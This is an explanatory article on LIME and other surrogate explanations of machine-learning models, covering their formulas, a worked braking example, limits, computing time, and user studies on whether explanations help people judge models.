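# Explaining automated decisions with simpler stand-in models: LIME, its limits, and what operators can use under time pressure

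## What is a surrogate explanation, and who needs one?

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that a person can see roughly what drove the complicated model's output. Software now scores loan applicants, suggests diagnoses and brakes cars, and much of it runs on models with far too many internal numbers for anyone to follow. Building a surrogate requires no access to those numbers. Someone feeds the complicated model many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a short list of weighted factors, or a small tree of yes-or-no questions, to the record. The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*

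In February 2022, for example, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Teslas whose automatic braking slowed them for no visible reason. The closing report, *ODI Resume* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. Drivers typically complained of losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the car. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, but said this did not mean it had found that no defect exists.

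The person with the override may also be outside the car. Under a German act in force since July 2021, a driverless vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside or enable a driving manoeuvre (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2021). Such a supervisor might see that a vehicle on a fast road has braked hard, that the camera shows an empty lane, and that a lorry is closing from behind. The supervisor would then have a few seconds to decide whether to let the braking stand or tell the vehicle to carry on. A line on the screen reading "dark band across the lane" would help a good deal, if it correctly identifies what made the model brake and the supervisor can read it in time.

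### Models and their stand-ins

A *model* here is a rule that a computer has derived from examples for turning an input into an output. The *features* of an input are the measurable properties the model uses, such as a vehicle's speed or the brightness of each point in a camera image. Many models output a *predicted probability*, a number between 0 and 1. A braking model might give 0.8 for "obstacle ahead", and the vehicle's software might brake whenever the number exceeds 0.5. The 0.8 is only the model's estimate, so the true share of such cases with an obstacle may be higher or lower than eight in ten.

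A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, write it as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where y is the output, a₀ is a baseline, the x's are the features and the k's are their weights. The sign of a weight shows whether the feature pushes the output up or down, and its size shows how hard. There is a catch, which the survey spells out: when two features move together, as sunshine and hard shadows do, the separate weights stop being a reliable guide to what each one contributes. A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions (is there a dark shape in the lane? is it getting closer?) in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

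People can follow either kind of model when it is small. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. This is why the usual definition of a surrogate emphasizes size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines a surrogate as a model, such as a tree, a list of rules or a sparse linear model, trained to approximate a "teacher" model while staying readable. In a sparse model, most weights are zero, so only a few factors remain.

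For the braking decision, a sparse linear surrogate might look like this (the numbers are invented):

0.80 = 0.15 + 0.60 (dark band across the lane) + 0.10 (low sun) − 0.05 (clear lane markings)

Each term counts only if the feature in brackets is present. If a supervisor sees the 0.60 and sees on the camera that the dark band is the shadow of a bridge, they have a reason to override the decision.

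This formula is a *local* surrogate. It holds, at best, for inputs close to the one at hand, such as the same stretch of road without the shadow or with the markings worn away. At night in the rain, the model may behave quite differently, which would make the formula useless. A *global* surrogate has to match the model over its whole range of inputs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes. For example, a single formula for day and night driving could describe neither. A larger surrogate can match the model more closely, but it is harder to read.

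LIME is also *model-agnostic*, meaning the same procedure works on any kind of model. It treats the model as a black box, one whose outputs a person can query but whose inner workings they do not use or cannot follow. Model-specific methods lack this generality, but Mumuni and Mumuni grant that such methods may offer better-tailored explanations.

All surrogate explanations are *post hoc*, meaning they are fitted to a model after it has been trained. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as a small tree that makes the decision itself, so the explanation always matches the decision. Mumuni and Mumuni describe the usual trade-off between the two. A post hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged but may not reflect the true rationale for its predictions. A readable model tends to be less accurate on complex tasks, though it can be competitive on simpler ones.

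### Matching the model and being right

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. *Accuracy* is how often a model is right about the world, or how close it comes. People easily confuse the two because a high score on either seems like a reason for confidence.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the mismatch between surrogate and model as the average of (g(x) − f(x))², where f(x) is the model's predicted probability for an input x and g(x) is the surrogate's. A lower average means higher fidelity. The formula doesn't include what was actually on the road, so a surrogate can score perfectly against a model that brakes for shadows. It will then give a high obstacle probability for the same shadows.

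An early experiment shows how often a faithful surrogate can repeat a model's errors. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik trained neural networks (models built from layers of many small weighted sums) on a heart-disease data set of 303 cases, then fitted decision trees to the networks' answers. On cases held back for testing, the networks were right 84.5% of the time and the trees 81.8%, and the trees agreed with the networks on 94.1%. Since the networks were wrong on 15.5% of cases and the trees differed from them on only 5.9%, the trees must have matched the networks but given the wrong diagnosis on at least 9.6% of cases.

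An operator should want a surrogate to reproduce the model's mistakes. A surrogate that left out the braking model's trouble with shadows would hide the problem the supervisor needed to see.

A faithful surrogate can still be a poor substitute for the model when making predictions, though. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. Both were scored by R², roughly the share of the variation that a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score. Against the network's predictions, the surrogate scored 0.92. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, while an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. A simple formula for insurance costs was therefore more accurate when fitted without the network. In contrast, Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease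 trees beat the trees that two standard algorithms grew directly from the data, the better of which reached 74.6%. Both surrogates were highly faithful, so fidelity doesn't explain the difference between the two cases.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on that range and on the top tenth. Both the network and its surrogate predicted real prices less accurately in the top tenth, and the network got worse by more. The surrogate's errors were larger than the network's in the middle range but smaller in the top tenth. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in both ranges, so a person watching only that score would not have noticed these changes.

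### Who reads the explanation, and for how long

A developer testing a model before release can spend minutes studying explanations and return to them the next day. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers without machine-learning expertise do a developer's job, marking the words that a text classifier (a model that sorts documents into categories) should not rely on. Each worker looked at ten explanations of ten words each and took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per explanation, including the marking. Three rounds, each with new workers, came to just under 11 minutes.

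On the road, the *operator*, the person who must accept, correct or stop an automated decision while it still matters, may have only about two seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control after an alert or a critical event. The mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 across conditions. They averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.61 seconds for drivers with a device in their hands.

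These figures give an order of magnitude at most, because almost all the studies used simulators and a remote supervisor is not a driver. They also measure the time people took rather than the time available, and drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when the experimenters gave them a larger time budget. The 2.72 seconds already include noticing the event, deciding, and getting hands and feet into position, but not reading an explanation. According to an earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. An operator would have to both read the explanation and respond within the available time.

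Some operators have more time. A doctor reading a computer's diagnosis may well have a minute to look at the reasons for it, and some of the evidence for surrogate explanations concerns people with at least that much time.

A person affected by a decision usually reads the explanation after the decision has taken effect, and may spend years getting it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer asked for information about the logic involved, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted. An Austrian court ruled on the dispute in October 2019, according to an opinion in the case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose own judgment came in February 2025. That judgment entitles the customer to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge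 the decision, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A short list of weighted factors might be enough to understand the decision. To challenge it, the customer also has to find out whether the facts that went into the model were true and whether the factors deserve their weight, and a fidelity score can't establish either.

These readers also have different decisions to make. Ribeiro and colleagues separate *trusting a prediction*, which means trusting one output enough to act on it, from *trusting a model*, which means expecting the model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They illustrate the first with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use what they know about flu to decide whether to accept the prediction.

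To illustrate the question of trusting a model, Ribeiro and colleagues borrow a case in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. A model that relies on this accidental correlation does well in testing, but there is no reason to expect it to do well elsewhere. Explanations that list "patient ID" as a factor would reveal the problem. The supervisor of the braking vehicle has to judge one prediction, and may reject it while trusting the model in general, so one local surrogate is the natural tool. A developer may refuse to release a model even after finding every prediction in a sample correct, because the answers came from the ID number. Since each explanation covers only its own neighbourhood, Ribeiro and colleagues propose giving the developer a varied selection of explained predictions.

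### From whole models to single decisions

Surrogates began as explanations of whole models. In the 1990s, neural networks often predicted better than the rules and trees that people could read, so researchers looked for ways to convert networks into rules or trees. Many of their methods required a particular network design or training procedure. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, only queried the network and built a tree from its answers, so in principle it could also work on other opaque systems. They capped the trees at 15 internal questions in their experiments. They conceded that in some domains only a very large tree, which would be hard to read, could describe a network with high fidelity.

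An explanation can cover a single decision instead of the whole network. By 2010, David Baehrens and colleagues were explaining individual decisions through gradients, which show how the prediction shifts as each feature changes slightly. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko were altering inputs and using game theory to divide the credit among features. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that the gradient method still depended on approximating the model globally, and that neither approach took account of how much a person can absorb, so an explanation could run to thousands of weights. LIME fits its surrogate only around the decision in question and lets the user limit the number of factors in the explanation.

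## How does LIME explain a single decision?

LIME hides pieces of the input at random, records how the model's output changes, and fits its short weighted list to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate this with a photograph of a tree frog in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plain-language companion to their research paper. They divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and make many copies with some of the patches greyed out. An image classifier then gives each copy a probability of "tree frog". They fit a linear model to those probabilities, counting errors more heavily on copies that resemble the original. The patches with the highest positive weights are the explanation, and here they were mainly the frog's face.

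The classifier had also given lower probabilities to "pool table" and "balloon". LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, but it can use the same altered copies for all of them because the classifier returns all its probabilities at once. The explanation for "pool table" highlighted the frog's eyes and hands, which look a bit like billiard balls on green cloth.

### Switching off pieces of the input

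An *interpretable component* is a piece of the input that a person can recognise and that LIME can switch on or off, such as a word in a text or a patch in a photograph. The model itself may use a less readable form of the input. A text classifier may convert words into long lists of numbers, and an image classifier takes three colour values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe each input in two ways. They write x for the full input as the model receives it, and x′ for a row of ones and zeros with one entry per component, where 1 means the component is present. Every component is present at the start, so x′ is all ones.

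LIME then makes *perturbations*, which are altered copies of the input. Each copy z has its own row z′, with a 0 for every component LIME has switched off. Ten components allow 1,024 combinations and forty allow more than a trillion, so LIME draws a random sample. In the 2016 paper, it randomly picks how many components to keep, then which ones. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe an image version that decides at random, separately for each patch, whether to hide it. If each patch has an even chance of being hidden, nearly every copy of a forty-patch image will have about half its patches hidden, and copies with only one or two hidden will almost never occur.

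How LIME turns off part of an input depends on the kind of data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists the usual substitutes. In an image, LIME fills the patch with a single colour, such as the patch's average. In a text, it deletes the word or replaces it with a placeholder. In a table, it replaces the value with another one, often drawn at random.

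The procedure is most complicated for tables. According to the documentation for the authors' LIME package, the software by default divides each numerical column into quarters, so a component reads "speed in the top quarter" rather than "speed 68 mph". It draws replacement values from a bell curve with the same spread as the training data, centred on the training average unless the user changes a setting to centre it on the case being explained. The sample therefore covers the whole data set, and only the weighting in the next step makes the explanation local.

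LIME feeds every copy to the model and records the output, f(z). By default, the package makes 5,000 copies for a table row and 1,000 for an image.

### The formulas

Copies close to the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the copy z, exp is the exponential function, and σ (sigma) is the *kernel width*, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A copy identical to the original has distance 0 and weight 1. With a small σ, even slightly altered copies get almost no weight. Changing σ can therefore change the explanation. The user also has to choose how to measure distance. Knab and colleagues write the formula with the straight-line distance between the two rows of ones and zeros. The squared distance is then the number of components switched off, and each one cuts the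 weight by the same factor.

The next formula measures how badly a surrogate g matches the model near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The Σ sums over all the perturbations. For each copy, f(z) is the model's output and g(z′) is the surrogate's, computed only from the row of ones and zeros. This is the squared mismatch that Burger uses to measure fidelity, with a weight for closeness added. Because of the squaring, one error of 0.2 adds as much to the sum as four errors of 0.1 at the same distance.

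A surrogate that used all forty patches would have the smallest loss, and nobody would want to read it. So LIME adds a penalty for complexity, and the full objective is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is the family of surrogates that the user allows, such as linear models or decision trees. Ω(g) (omega) measures how complex the surrogate g is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. "Argmin" means the surrogate in G for which the expression in brackets is smallest. That surrogate, ξ(x) (xi), is the explanation of the decision on x.

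In the version of LIME that Ribeiro and colleagues use, Ω is zero for a linear surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for anything longer. K, the *explanation length*, is therefore a hard cap that someone has to pick beforehand, so LIME doesn't make the gradual trade-off between fit and brevity that the sum suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that K could be as big as the user can handle, but don't discuss the choice further.

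Finding the best K components exactly would mean trying every set of K, and there are more than 800 million ways to choose ten patches out of forty. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut called the *Lasso*, a linear fit that minimises the loss plus λ times the total size of the weights, where λ (lambda) is a number the user can adjust. When λ is very high, every weight is zero. As λ falls, components enter the formula, usually one at a time, and LIME stops once K of them are in. Because the penalty has shrunk their weights, LIME keeps the chosen components but recalculates their weights by least squares, which makes L as small as possible.

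The package departs from this procedure. For K up to 6, it adds components to the list one at a time. For larger K, it fits all the components at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The Lasso is optional. The final fit is *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Two people who report "LIME" results may therefore have run somewhat different procedures.

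### A braking decision worked in full

Suppose that a braking model gives a score of 0.9 and the car brakes. There are two interpretable components, "object in lane" and "wet road", and both are present. (The numbers are again invented.) With an object on a dry road the model gives 0.4, with a wet road and no object 0.2, and with neither 0.1. Since there are only four combinations, each can go into the fit once, with no random sampling. Let the weight halve for each component switched off, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2. Least squares then gives

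g = −0.078 + 0.567 (object in lane) + 0.367 (wet road)

| Object in lane | Wet road | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.856 | 0.044 |
| yes | no | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.489 | −0.089 |
| no | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.289 | −0.089 |
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.078 | 0.178 |

The surrogate's figure of 0.567 for the object is a weighted average of two drops in the model's score. Removing the object lowers the score by 0.7 on a wet road, from 0.9 to 0.2, and by 0.3 on a dry road, from 0.4 to 0.1. The wet-road rows are closer to the actual situation and carry twice the weight, so the average is (2 × 0.7 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.567. The same calculation for the wet road gives (2 × 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.367. Least squares reduces to a simple average like this with these weights, but not with all weights.

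So the 0.567 blends the object's effects on wet and dry roads, and removing the object doesn't change the model's score by that amount on either. A supervisor who reads "object 0.57, wet road 0.37" might conclude that a wet road alone pushes the car well towards braking, but in this model it adds 0.1. The rest of the wet road's weight comes from its effect when there is also an object in the lane.

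The surrogate gives 0.856 for the actual situation, where the model gives 0.9. For an empty, dry road, it gives its intercept, −0.078, which is impossible as a probability. A linear formula can produce values outside the range 0 to 1, and the fit has its largest error in this row, which has the smallest weight. The intercept therefore doesn't estimate how the model behaves on such a road.

The surrogate's two factors together explain 93% of the weighted variance in the model's four scores. The weighted average of those scores is 0.544. Squaring each score's distance from that average, multiplying it by the row's weight and adding up the results gives 0.2456. The same sum for the surrogate's errors, in the last column, is 0.0178, so the share explained is 1 − 0.0178/0.2456, or 93%.

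With K = 1, the list keeps only the object, and the surrogate becomes 0.167 + 0.567 × (object in lane). It explains 65% of the variance and gives 0.733 for the actual situation. Adding the wet road raises the variance explained by about 27 percentage points.

The missing 7% is the *interaction*, the part of the score that depends on both components being present together. One can write this model exactly as

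f = 0.1 + 0.3 (object) + 0.1 (wet road) + 0.4 (object and wet road together)

The last term, the joint effect, is the largest, but a list that gives each component a single weight cannot include it. The 93% still looks reassuring because the two separate weights absorb most of that effect. A decision tree with two questions, "object in lane?" and "wet road?", would reproduce all four scores.

The example also shows why LIME refits after the Lasso. The object enters the formula when λ falls below 0.567, and the wet road when it falls below 0.367. At λ = 0.4, only the object is in the formula, but the Lasso has shrunk its weight to 0.167, which makes it look as if the object hardly mattered. The least-squares refit restores the weight to 0.567.

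Ridge regression similarly shrinks the weights when there are few perturbations. On these four rows, a ridge penalty of 1 would cut the object's weight to 0.189. If the four combinations were spread evenly over 5,000 perturbations, the same penalty would change the weight by about a thousandth.

### Where a weighted list fails

Ribeiro and colleagues themselves named two situations in which LIME cannot give a faithful explanation. One is when the components cannot represent the cause of the decision. They imagine a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The brown tone runs through every patch, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot describe it. LIME will still return its K patches with weights, and a reader may well mistake them for the reason. A braking model that reacts to glare over the whole camera image would pose the same problem.

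The cause can also be a distinct object that the patches split up or absorb into a larger area. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort scanned documents into 16 categories. Many of the documents carry identification codes specific to their category, and earlier research had found that networks often rely on these codes instead of the content. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 documents with two kinds of component: patches from SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, and boxes that character-recognition software drew around pieces of text.

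With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of the 60 documents. With SLIC patches, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst reading a short list would have missed it. This comparison doesn't measure how often the text boxes miss the code, because it includes only documents where they had already found it. But when other researchers covered up the codes, accuracy dropped substantially, so the boxes were probably right.

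The fit was also better with text boxes. Telnoff and colleagues measured it by R², the same kind of figure as the 93% in the braking example. It averaged 0.22 with SLIC patches and 0.56 with text boxes. Quickshift, LIME's default patch-making algorithm for images, reached 0.39. All of these are far below 0.93, and real explanations of image classifiers may often have an R² closer to these values.

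Painting over a patch may not remove the object in it, even when the patch contains exactly the right object. Lindl and colleagues used LIME to explain why a network had classified a photograph as "band-aid", and LIME failed to rank the band-aid as the most important patch. They tried eight fill colours, including black and the average colour of the neighbouring patches, and none worked. They point out that the method struggles when the fill resembles what it replaces, or when the outline of the patch still reveals the object. When they had an image-generating model paint in a plausible background instead, the band-aid ranked first. That result comes from one picture, but over 100 images the change also modestly improved a score based on whether the network still recognises the object in the highlighted part of the picture.

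Ribeiro and colleagues also describe models that curve so strongly, even close to the input, that no straight-line formula fits them. The interaction in the braking example is a mild case. A severe case is a model that checks whether a car's sensors are healthy. It gives 0.9 when the camera and the radar agree about an object, whether both report it or neither does, and 0.1 when they disagree. Suppose both report an object. With the same weights as before, LIME assigns 0.267 to each sensor's report, with an intercept of 0.189. This formula explains only 20% of the variance, and if neither sensor reports an object, it gives 0.189 where the model gives 0.9. It still looks like a sensible explanation with two equal reasons.

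Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbations and showing the estimate to the user. The software already computes R² and the surrogate's own output for the original input along with the weights, so a display could put the surrogate's 0.856 next to the model's 0.9. In the sensor example it would put 0.722 next to 0.9, and an R² of 0.20 would be a clear warning. In the sepia case there might be no warning, because if greying out patches happened to lower the "retro" score steadily, the fit could be good even though the list left out the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed using the estimate to choose between kinds of surrogate, such as a tree when a linear formula fits badly, but left this for later work.

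### How long it takes

Most of the work is running the model repeatedly, so the time for one explanation depends mainly on how long the model takes per input and on the number of perturbations. The size of the data set doesn't matter. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbations to explain a prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees (1,000 in this case), in just under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took them around 10 minutes.

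Both figures have since fallen. In *Local MDI+* (2025), LIME took 0.43 to 0.55 seconds per case for forests of 1,000 trees on 16 processor cores, and 0.11 to 0.24 seconds for forests of 100. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME on a later version of Inception with a data-centre graphics processor and averaged 4.4 seconds per image. That is more than a hundred times faster than the earlier 10 minutes, though the comparison is loose because the hardware and the network have both changed.

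For a driver, 4.4 seconds is still too long. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' studies took over in 2.72 seconds on average, so the explanation would typically arrive after the driver had acted. The more realistic perturbations that revealed the band-aid raise the time to between 12 and 13 seconds. Explaining a decision by a forest that uses a table of sensor readings could take about half a second, which leaves some time to read the explanation.

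LIME takes longer on some image tasks. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison of explanation methods on remote-sensing images, LIME averaged 28.63 seconds per explanation. DeepLIFT and LRP, which trace a prediction back through the network's layers, took 0.26 and 0.38 seconds. They are faster because they don't run the network on hundreds of altered images, but they need access to its inner workings.

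Using fewer perturbations saves time, but the explanation may then change from one run to the next. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports that repeatable explanations of how pathology reports were classified required about 50,000 perturbations per report. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the time from a few seconds to a few minutes. Telnoff and colleagues found that LIME's explanations became stable after fewer perturbations when a document had a small number of well-chosen regions. The method in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) starts with a pool of random copies and picks those that are close to the original and should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The early copies account for most of this reduction, and later ones add less and less.

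When a model produces a steady stream of scores, the natural time limit for explaining one is the gap until the next. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) studies alarms in data centres, using simulated readings every ten seconds and an explanation method other than LIME. The system computed a new explanation only when the score moved away from its recent average, the inputs had drifted, or the old explanation had reached an age limit. This happened at about 8% of the temperature readings and 5% of the power readings. Otherwise, the screen showed the previous explanation, labelled as such. In a timing test, the average computing time per reading fell from about 63 milliseconds to about 10. Reusing explanations may suit an engineer watching a slow fault develop, but when a car brakes suddenly, there is no earlier explanation of the event to show.

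Cost is often the obstacle to using LIME on large language models. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) put the cost of explaining 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o at more than $100, since each explanation takes about 1,000 queries and OpenAI charges for every one. They propose running LIME on a cheaper language model instead. First they test on a sample of inputs whether the cheap model's explanations fit the expensive model nearly as well as its own would. Then, for each new input, they use the cheap model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. This cut the cost by 88% and kept over 90% of the fidelity.

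## Do these explanations help people judge a model when they have time?

People with time to study LIME's explanations can often tell that a model relies on the wrong things, at least when the fault is obvious once pointed out. There is much less evidence that explanations help people make better individual decisions. Most of the evidence that LIME helps people find faults comes from experiments in the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, first with simulated users and then with real ones.

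### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether LIME finds the features that a model actually uses. They trained two kinds of readable model, decision trees and sparse linear classifiers, to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. The words each model used were known, and there were at most ten for any one review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model. A simpler method, which repeatedly deletes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the trees, because deleting a single word often has no effect on a tree's prediction. A ten-word list could include every word these models used for a review, so the result is weak evidence of how well LIME explains models that draw on hundreds of words.

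In the second test, Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user had only the explanation, so it removed the words from LIME's formula and checked whether the formula's prediction changed. The simulated user scored higher with LIME than with the three rival methods, on a measure that penalises both trusting untrustworthy predictions and distrusting trustworthy ones.

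In the third test, a simulated user chose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words that were twice as common in one class as in the other, but only in the training and validation data. They then looked for pairs of random forests with almost identical validation accuracy whose accuracy on fresh data differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on such words. It chose the better model more often with LIME than with the deletion method. Unlike the simulated user, a real person might not recognise every bad word on sight.

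### Choosing which decisions to explain

The simulated user also did much better with a few explanations selected for variety than with the same number drawn at random. The selection method, which Ribeiro and colleagues call *submodular pick*, starts from a reading budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at.

LIME first explains every case in a data set. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of factor j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. The importance of a factor over the whole data set is

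Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

so a factor that helps to explain many cases scores highly. The coverage of a set of cases V is

c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V] · Iⱼ

The term in front of Iⱼ is 1 if factor j appears in at least one of the chosen explanations and 0 otherwise, so a second explanation with the same factors adds nothing to the coverage. The aim is to find the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage.

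Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one case at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. "Submodular" means that coverage has diminishing returns, so a case never adds more to a larger selection than it would have added to a smaller one. This property guarantees that the algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Suppose a developer has time to review two of five explained braking decisions, and every listed factor has a weight of 1. "Vehicle ahead" appears four times, so its importance is √4 = 2. "Wet road" appears three times, so its importance is √3, or about 1.73. The other two factors each have an importance of 1.

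| Decision | Factors in the explanation | Coverage added as first pick | Coverage added after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vehicle ahead, wet road | 3.73 | 0 |
| B | vehicle ahead, wet road | 3.73 | 0 |
| C | vehicle ahead, wet road, brake lights | 4.73 | already picked |
| D | vehicle ahead | 2 | 0 |
| E | shadow | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm picks C and then E, so the developer sees that the model once braked for a shadow. Two decisions drawn at random would include E only 40% of the time. But if a sixth decision listed two factors found nowhere else, it would add 2 and replace E. A small selection can therefore leave out a rare fault, even a dangerous one.

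The method works only with factors that mean the same thing in every case, such as words or table columns. An image patch doesn't mean the same thing from one image to the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection of images to later work.

### Crowd workers and graduate students

In their first two experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that sorted messages from a well-known newsgroup collection into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier had learned from coincidences in the training data. For example, the word "Posting", part of the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second version after removing many such words from the messages.

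On the usual test, which used messages from the same collection, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the cleaned one 88.6%. Anyone going by that test would have chosen the first classifier, but it did worse on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, which stood in for the real world, scoring 57.3% against the cleaned one's 69.0%.

Crowd workers saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side for six documents, with six words in each explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The four conditions, with 100 workers each, combined LIME or the deletion method with documents chosen at random or for variety (submodular pick). Workers were good at picking the better classifier in all four conditions, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick.

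The second experiment was the word-marking task described earlier, in which workers improved the worse classifier over three rounds. Ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of those, and five more cleaned each of the results, producing 250 final classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and rose more when submodular pick chose the documents. Along each path, workers removed about 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection.

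In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

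These results are encouraging for developers, but the flaws were easy to recognise, and the researchers had planted them or already knew of them. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object that people choosing between the classifiers were comparing a model that fits human beliefs with one that plainly doesn't. People can see without expertise that "Posting" has little to do with atheism. When two models differ less obviously, people may be unable to tell which is better.

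The husky experiment also had no comparison group. All the students looked at the same ten pictures twice, and some might have spotted the snow on a second look without the explanations. The test didn't include a sound model, so it can't show whether explanations would have made students suspicious of one of those too. No one in any of the three experiments faced a deadline or had to accept or reject a decision that was about to take effect.

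Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) supplied the missing comparison groups in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Crowd workers studied a biased husky classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to new pictures, with 30 workers per condition. By the third session, workers who saw no explanations were right 62.9% of the time, and those who saw heatmaps unrelated to the model were right 61.4% of the time. With six real explanation methods, scores ranged from 67.9% to 84.1%. LIME wasn't among the six, but Occlusion, which also works by hiding parts of the image, reached 78.1%. So explanations probably did help the students in the 2016 study notice the snow.

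The benefit disappeared on a harder task. When Colin and colleagues used photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, workers without explanations scored 58.8% in the last session, and workers with explanations scored between 54.1% and 62.6%, depending on which of the six methods was used. Errors on varied photographs may have no single visible cause that recurs from picture to picture, as snow does.

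### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who has learned how a model works from an explanation should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this in two ways. In *forward simulation*, a person studies some examples and then predicts the model's output for new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input with the model's output and predicts the output for an edited version of that input.

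In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students first studied 16 examples with only the model's predictions, then predicted its output for a set of new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal showed no explanations for the new inputs, because LIME's output would have revealed the answer. They also balanced the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, so students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

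The 32 undergraduates gave more than 2,100 answers. On a table of personal data, where the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, LIME raised their accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%. On film reviews, it raised their accuracy by 0.99 points from about 63%. The margin of error was around nine points for both, so the gain on film reviews is indistinguishable from zero.

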